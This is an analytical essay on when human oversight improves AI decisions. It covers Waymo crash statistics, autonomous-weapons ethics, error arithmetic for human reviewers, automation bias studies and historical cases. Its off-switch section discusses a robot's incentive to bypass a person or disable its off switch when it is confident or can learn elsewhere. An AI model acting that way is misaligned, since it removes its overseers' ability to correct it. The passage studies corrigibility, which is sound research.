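| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

A car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it, and rear-end crashes have fallen least. They now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

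### The independent estimate, and why it differs

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 977 incidents that the driverless car companies together reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped about a quarter, mostly because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving or nothing like a crash happened. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159.

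That judgement is subjective, but Teoh and colleagues could check it roughly against the records. Police involvement appeared in the reports for 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". The researchers counted the "maybe" crashes against the companies.

Waymo cars with no driver were involved in 64 of the 159 crashes, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same four urban areas covered 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40% less often, but the sample is small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

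The headline figures of 68% and 82% differ mainly because IIHS's 68% covers all reportable crashes, including those that only damage property. On injuries alone, the two estimates nearly agree, but the human crash rates behind them are far apart. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

Part of that gap comes from an adjustment for crashes that people never report. If 32% go unreported, the true number is about 1.5 times the number on record, and Waymo scales up the human injury rate accordingly. Teoh and colleagues do not adjust the human figures. They remove minor incidents from Waymo's count, such as one where somebody complained of pain but left. This is also why their injury rate for Waymo is 0.28 per million miles, while Waymo's own figure is 0.67. Both methods are at least consistent,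 because each applies the same definition of harm to Waymo and to human drivers, though Teoh and colleagues use a stricter one.

Most of the gap in San Francisco probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues compare Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars then kept roughly to San Francisco. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and prone to crashes. The IIHS comparison therefore probably understates Waymo's safety in San Francisco, where it finds a reduction of only 35% in all police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Waymo's weighting seems right in principle, but it depends on a statistical model of where crashes happen. The official mileage figures for San Francisco also jumped in 2024, possibly because of an error. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash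 rate was about the same as that of human drivers, but this was based on two crashes in little more than half a million miles.

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people to hurt rather than from good driving, since about half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes had nobody on board. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off are also down by 82%. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference. Seven of the 64 crashes had an unknown injury outcome. Counting unknown outcomes as injuries on both sides of the comparison would lower the reduction IIHS reported from 81% to about 75%.

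The two estimates are less independent than they look, because both use Waymo's mileage and the crash reports that Waymo files. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need the mileage, because it examines only the types of crash that happen. It covers every company that files reports, and its findings are consistent with the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. In Waymo's figures, for example, collisions at intersections make up about 40% of the injury crashes expected from people but only 8% of Waymo's. However, the mix of crash types does not measure how often crashes happen, since a fleet that crashed ten times as often could have the same mix. Insurance claims provide another check. In a study based on insurers' data, Waymo reports that its cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers across 25 million miles.

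### Why deaths are harder to compare

Few people die per mile of human driving, so deaths are hard to study even in a fleet of this size. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) reports 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026. At any of these rates, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles.

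The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so it is only a rough guide to city streets. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about six over the distance Waymo drove. This figure differs from the national one partly because it counts every driver involved, and a crash that kills one person may involve several drivers.

With three deaths expected, a fleet with the average death rate would still have about a one in five chance of one death or none. A fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. With one death, it would need about 430 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash, the one involving the motorcyclist. The company says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths meaningfully, so it counts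 them together with serious injuries.

Serious-injury crashes are down by 95%, and deaths have probably fallen too, though perhaps not by as much. The crashes that badly injure people are mostly the sort that kill them, but the inference from injuries to deaths is weaker if the machine's rare failures are unlike a person's. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and probably made the injuries worse. A human driver would have been more likely to realise that somebody was under the car. An average over ordinary miles is a poor measure of the risk of failures like that one, or of a faulty update that reaches a whole fleet at once.

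### What the driving record supports

In the places where Waymo's cars have driven, they injure people much less often per mile than the average human driver does, even though nobody approves their decisions before they take effect. They are a better counterexample than the thermostat to the claim that AI systems are dangerous simply because they act without a human in the loop, since a car in city traffic can kill people and a thermostat can hardly hurt anybody.

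Waymo's safety record, however, reflects both the software and the remote workers whom a car can ask for more information in unusual situations. This arrangement resembles the level on Feng and colleagues' scale where the user acts as a consultant. Nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the record would be without these workers.

The record also covers only Waymo, not driverless cars in general. Other companies do not publish their full mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates, and a company with bad figures would have little reason to publish them. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the cars were safer "on a limited scale" and that the current reporting system could not track a large expansion. The comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo paused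 its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites.

The choice of human drivers for comparison affects how impressive the figures are. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right standard for a city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace some of its present traffic, because those are the drivers it has. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver should want a stricter standard, but Waymo says that no public data on taxis would allow the comparison. The insurance study partly addressed this by comparing Waymo with drivers of only the newest cars, who make fewer claims than average. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

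A lower rate of harm per mile could still mean more total harm if the number of miles, *N* in the formula, grew enough. With an injury rate 82% lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before injuries rose. That much growth seems unlikely in a city, but it might be likelier with a refund agent, which costs almost nothing to run and could easily make ten times as many decisions as the clerk did.

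### Soldiers

Nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm in driving, and there are millions of human crashes to compare with. War lacks both that agreement and comparable data. Armies don't record how often soldiers could have fired but didn't, so even the human error rate is mostly guesswork. The two sides in this debate have argued largely from general claims about what people and machines are like.

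Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He began with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property when there was no need. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect, and 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

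Arkin thought that robots could eventually do better than human soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until its target is confirmed, even if it is destroyed while waiting. It has no fear or desire for revenge. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect, which Arkin thought had contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working beside soldiers could also report crimes, which might make the soldiers behave better too.

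His proposed safeguard was an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. The governor checks each proposed attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules. It permits the attack only if no prohibition applies and the robot's orders require it, then looks for the weapon and line of fire that would do the least damage to civilians. In Wiener's terms, this would be a constraint, not a preference. But the governor depends on the description of the scene it receives. If the robot's sensors classify a farmer with a shovel as a fighter with a rifle, the governor will check the rules correctly and let the robot kill him.

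The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, argued that a machine might recognise a human being, but nobody could give it a usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians only as people who are not combatants, and leaves the rest to judgement. In many wars fighters wear no uniform, so telling them from civilians depends on understanding what people are doing and why.

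The law also forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the expected military advantage. Sharkey divided this requirement, called proportionality, into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and timing that will do the least harm, which software already helped with. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth the harm. He knew of no way to measure military advantage against civilian lives, and concluded that a machine could not make the decision.

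Sharkey's doubts about recognition hold up less well today than his doubts about proportionality, because machines now interpret images and situations far better than they did in 2012. A battlefield is still a hard test, since the enemy will try to fool the system, which people rarely do to a robotaxi. The lack of a measure for proportionality is a problem for Arkin as well as for Sharkey. If nobody can say what the right answer was, nobody can show whether a machine or an officer gets it right more often.

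Arkin and Sharkey also applied different standards. Arkin asked whether a robot could behave better than soldiers actually do, while Sharkey asked whether it could do what the law requires. Both could be right, since the survey suggests that many soldiers fall short of the law too. But the survey covered only people, and Arkin had no matching figures for robots, so his argument is a reason to make the comparison, not evidence that robots would behave better. He was thinking of robots working alongside soldiers, not replacing them, on narrow missions such as clearing a building or finding a sniper.

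### Objections that do not depend on error rates

Suppose somebody did run the comparison and found that the machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers would have. Some philosophers would still object, because they think it can be wrong in itself to leave such a decision to a machine.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, gave the most influential of these objections in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who would be responsible. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and a system that learns will do things they never chose. The commander ordered the mission, but the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less the commander can predict or control it. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who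 can decide to kill but are not fully answerable for it. He argued that fighting a just war requires somebody we can fairly hold responsible for each death, so it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

Holding the commander responsible for sending out a weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict works well when the commander was reckless. It works less well when the commander had good evidence that the weapon was safe and it then did something terrible. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller addressed that case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build bridges to a set standard of reliability, and occasionally one that met the standard collapses without anyone deserving blame. Simpson and Müller argued that a weapon should be judged morally by whether it distributes the risks of war fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate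 how reliable it must be.

The bridge comparison is only a partial answer, though, because soldiers intend to kill people, whereas a bridge collapse is an accident. Still, an organization can be held responsible even when no individual made the fatal choice. The Cruise car that dragged the pedestrian had no driver to blame, but Teoh and colleagues recount that the company took its driverless cars off the road and NHTSA imposed a consent order on it for failing to report the crash fully. An army that used autonomous weapons could accept responsibility in the same way, though it is much less certain that it would do so for deaths in another country.

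The objection from human dignity is that a person has a claim to have another human being at least consider whether to kill them. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that a machine cannot grasp what a human life is worth, so people should not let it decide who dies. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that it makes no difference to the victims' dignity whether the weapon that kills them has a crew. An officer who orders an artillery barrage may never see the people it kills either.

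Defenders of the objection can answer that the officer at least decided to fire at that place, but the same may be true of whoever sends out an autonomous weapon, if they choose a small enough area and a short enough time. Insisting on soldiers could also lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in a village and machines would kill five, the villagers might reasonably prefer the machines.

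Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised two objections to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They argued first that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a robot cannot reproduce it. This is partly a prediction that robots will make mistakes, and it has less force against systems that learn from examples than against a governor that works through a list. Their second objection would apply even to a robot that made no mistakes. They imagined a racist who enlists because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, and a sociopath who is unmoved by other people's deaths. Both might fight in a just war and obey every rule, yet many people would be uneasy about sending them. They argued that a machine resembles the sociopath because, even when it spares a child, it cannot do so on the grounds that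 killing the child would be wrong.

That unease may be partly about what the sociopath will do once the rules no longer suit him, which is a worry about error rates. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also concluded only that a machine's decisions are deficient in one respect. Saving enough civilian lives could outweigh that deficiency. The objection seems to matter much less for cars, because a passenger wants the car to stop for a child and has little reason to care why it stops.

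Pope Leo XIV has taken a stricter position. On 30 October 2026 he told AI experts at the Vatican that decisions about using force and about anyone's life or liberty must always have "effective, informed and responsible" human oversight, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He also opposed legal personhood for AI systems because it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". UA.News' *Pope Leo XIV urges human control over AI weapons and borders* reports that he raised a version of the dignity objection in the same speech, saying that a target list or border database can reduce a person to an entry in the data.

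Pope Leo's view of responsibility differs from Sparrow's. According to IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo's Warning About AI Weapons Reveals a Wider Divide* (2026), his May 2026 encyclical says that the people who design, authorise and use military technology must remain accountable for what it does. If they are accountable, there is no responsibility gap in principle, and the danger is that they will use the machine as an excuse. The word "always" also means that no error rate would be low enough to justify leaving such decisions to a machine. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will reject that. But the Pope asked for effective and informed oversight, and an officer can't provide that if he approves targets faster than he can read about them.

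## Working out what a human check would catch

The value of a human check depends on the share *c* of errors that the reviewer catches, as in the earlier formula for harm, and also on something that formula left out: the share *f* of the system's correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the system errs at rate *p*, the error rate after the check is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term is the errors that the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors that the reviewer adds.

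Suppose the shop has grown, and the refund agent now decides 10,000 claims a day. It gets 2% wrong, which is 200 errors a day if nobody checks. A careful clerk who catches 50% of the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct decisions misses 100 errors and adds 49, for a total of 149. A hurried clerk who catches 20% and wrongly overturns 1% misses 160 and adds 98, for a total of 258. That is more than the original 200, so the shop would do better without the hurried clerk in the loop. The manager may not notice, because the clerk can point to 40 real catches a day, while the 98 new errors look like ordinary decisions.

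The check reduces errors only if

*c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When the agent gets 2% wrong, *c* has to be more than 49 times *f* for the check to reduce errors. The careful clerk's *c* is 100 times *f*, so the check helps. But the same clerk can start adding errors if the agent improves. When the agent gets only 0.2% wrong, *c* has to be more than 499 times *f*, and the clerk would turn 20 errors a day into about 60.

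Checking fewer claims can help. Suppose the agent can pick out 500 doubtful claims that contain 100 of its 200 errors. Within that group *p* is 20%, so *c* only has to be more than four times *f*. Even the hurried clerk, reading only those claims, would remove 20 errors and add 4, leaving 184. This depends on the agent correctly identifying its doubtful decisions, and it does nothing about the errors the agent makes with confidence.

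The two kinds of mistake may also have different costs. If a missed error costs *M* and an added one costs *A*, the check does more good than harm when *pcM* > (1 − *p*)*fA*. Suppose each of the agent's errors costs $50, but each of the clerk's costs only $5 because the customer complains and the shop corrects it. The hurried clerk saves $2,000 a day and adds $490 in costs, a gain of $1,510 even though the total number of errors rises. That gain would hardly cover the wages, since reading 10,000 claims at a minute each would keep 21 people busy for eight hours. If the clerk's mistakes cost $150 each instead, the shop loses money even with the careful clerk, who saves $5,000 and adds $7,350.

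A shop can measure both rates by slipping claims with known answers into the clerk's queue. Few organisations seem to do this before deciding whether to keep a person in the loop.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) does similar arithmetic for a robot and a person who can switch it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. It moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

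Suppose the robot believes that its action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 8. If the person errs with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

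The robot should therefore wait as long as *e* is below one third.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, because the person's choice gives the robot information about how good the action is. A lightning strike that disabled the robot would give it no such information, so the robot has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the person.

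The case for waiting weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.98, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2*e*, so it should wait only for a person who errs less than about 4% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's goal is clearly to drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

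People may also err less when more is at stake. One model in the paper sets the probability that a person allows an action of value *U* at 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means poorer judgement. With β = 10, the person in the example blocks the good action 27% of the time but allows the bad one only 12% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 5.4, which is still more than acting at once.

For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

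Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here E[π′] is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person allows good and bad actions equally often, E[π′] is zero and waiting can't help. This corresponds to a refund clerk for whom *c* equals *f*.

A robot that is extremely unsure of what people want would rarely be useful, though it might seem the safest kind to build. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's uncertainty should match what it doesn't know. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between safety and usefulness.

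The game covers one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot could learn elsewhere, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot wants what is best for the person, so the result gives no assurance about a system with other aims. The result is a good argument for keeping a competent reviewer while nobody knows whether the system's confidence is justified, but not for keeping an incompetent one.

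### Whether people improve on the system's decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the task was to choose among fixed options, as a refund clerk does, the latter gap was 0.27.

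The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the system at the task, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the system was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the system 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the system 73% and the two together 69%. This is likely because people who are good at a task can also tell when the system is wrong.

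By this evidence, the shop should ask whether its clerk would decide claims better than the agent if each worked alone. If not, having the clerk check the agent's decisions will probably make them worse. But this result is an average over very different experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same 74 papers and finds that most of the research neglected features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Combinations did somewhat better where participants got this feedback. Explaining the AI's advice was associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they didn't. These are only comparisons between studies, but telling a clerk how past claims turned out takes little effort.

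AI systems have also improved a lot since 2023, so they should now do better alone in more cases. Medical trials suggest the same. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that compared doctors who saw the AI's diagnosis first with doctors who saw it after forming their own. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups did better than doctors without AI, but doctors working with the AI again did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

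These were written cases, so somebody had already gathered the facts. A human check would probably add most when a doctor examines the patient, because the doctor may notice something that never reaches the model.

Judges usually have more information than the algorithm that advises them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide on bail with the help of an algorithm and may override it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, according to the working-paper version. A court that measured the accuracy of its judges' overrides could learn which judges to let override more often. In another court with a weaker algorithm, most judges might do better than the algorithm when they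 override it.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, lowers *c*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes it to people overlooking signs of an error or believing that the system is more likely to be right than they are. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

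In the clearest experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. They assigned each image a category on the standard scale of how suspicious it looks. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The last column below applies the error formula to a set in which 12 of 40 suggestions are wrong.

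| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Error rate after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Anyone who copied every suggestion would have had an error rate of 30%. Only the most experienced group did better, and only slightly. The experiment exaggerates the danger in practice, because no hospital would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But reviewers who accept most of the wrong suggestions from a bad system probably won't catch many from a good one, since they will have more reason to trust it.

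Training does not seem to be enough to ensure that people catch an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received recommendations without errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows the effect of the errors but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

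A simple change to the interface helped in a similar trial with 72 doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who were told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark and saw a traffic light next to each recommendation scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Ratings from three other AI models determined the colour of the light, so part of the improvement may have come from an automated check that showed doctors where to look.

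Automation bias is not always so large. In an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved their estimate across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments. It corrected a mistake in 29 of these and introduced one in 38, so the net effect was slightly harmful. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors bigger. In a trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's help improved pathologists' accuracy more often than it hurt. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in only 12 of those.

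The direction of the error may matter too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI had. A list marked each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 for some of them and 2 for the others. When the fair grade was 8, the teachers' own grades still missed it by about 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and the gap was 22% larger if they thought an AI had. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. An AI refund agent that refuses too many claims may therefore get an easier review than one that pays too many. However, the reward for taking part in the survey was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some teachers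 may not have checked carefully.

### Rejecting right advice

Some reviewers do harm mainly by raising *f*. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits on 45 difficult questions about food stamps, the US programme that helps poor households buy food. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% right. The others saw a suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the accuracy of these suggestions from 53% to 100%.

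With suggestions that were at least 96% accurate, the caseworkers got about 76% right, up from 49%. They would have got at least 96% by copying every suggestion. On the hardest questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got 65% right. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy on easy questions by two thirds. So the caseworkers accepted some wrong suggestions and rejected some correct ones, presumably because they could not tell them apart. Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to look anything up. In their real jobs they could check the policy manual, which would probably help them accept more of the correct suggestions and reject more of the wrong ones.

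In an experiment for the European Commission, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 bank and human resources staff in Italy and Germany to choose whom to lend to or hire. Some received recommendations from a fair AI and others from a discriminatory one. Both groups followed the recommendations 55% of the time, so although they often overruled the AI, they were no more likely to do so when it discriminated. This is close to the case in the off-switch game where waiting for the person can't help.

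Most of these experiments used invented cases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise coding agents, describes research on oversight as largely artificial checking tasks or pure theory. One exception is *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (2026), a field experiment in which Arni and Körtner gave caseworkers at public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would stay out of work. The agencies wanted the caseworkers to spend more effort on people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers changed their behaviour, but not in that way. An organisation that wants to know what its own reviewers do with a system's output will have to watch them at work.

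### Supervisors who lose practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation tends to undermine the human check it depends on. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again. The operator then has to take over when things are going wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators step in so rarely.

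People are also bad at watching for rare events. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task much like baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In the refund calculation, a fall in *p* from 2% to 0.2% made the check ten times harder to justify even with *c* unchanged. If errors become rarer, the clerk will probably also catch a smaller share of them.

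Evidence of lost skill has grown since Bainbridge wrote. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hands-on flying was rusty but mostly intact, but many struggled to track the aircraft's position without the computer or to recognise a failed instrument. This is worrying because supervisors need these mental skills more than manual ones.

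Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres had the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the change took only a few months. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop.

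A person may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those who used the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Refund clerks hired after a shop starts using the agent could have the same problem, because they will never have decided claims themselves.

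The most studied failure of a human supervisor happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with an employee behind the wheel, so there was a human on the loop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never classified her as a pedestrian. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and relied on the employee to step in. The employee had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash.

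The board named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing cause. Several months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees in each car to one. A court later sentenced the employee to three years' probation, but Uber was also responsible, because it had built a car that needed an alert human and then given that human almost nothing to do for hours. Waymo, by contrast, puts nobody behind the wheel, so it had to make the car itself good enough to drive safely.

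### Petrov and the *Vincennes*

People who want a human in the loop often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Ground radar also showed nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new and unreliable. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) attributes his decision to his understanding of the machine's limits, and adds that he had 30 minutes to make it.

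On 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported a fighter jet descending towards the ship, and the captain gave the order to fire. The Navy's investigation concluded that the Aegis data were accurate and that stress and expectation had probably led the crew to misread them, as Arkin also thought. The display may also have contributed to the mistake. According to one later account, the computer had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a different plane that was descending, and the captain asked about the old number.

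Petrov caught an error, which raises *c*, and the crew of the *Vincennes* replaced correct information with a wrong judgement, which raises *f*. The two cases don't show how often people do either, but their circumstances suggest when a check is likely to work. Petrov had radar data that did not depend on the satellites, and he knew how the warning system could fail. The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats, its captain had only a few minutes to decide, and the crew expected an attack. Petrov's check could still have gone wrong. He later said he had been only about half sure, and a different officer might have passed the warning on.

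### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites at least 168. The US military was using Maven, a system from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps select and rank targets.

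People reportedly made the final decision in the Minab strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said humans kept authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. The Pentagon has not published its investigation.

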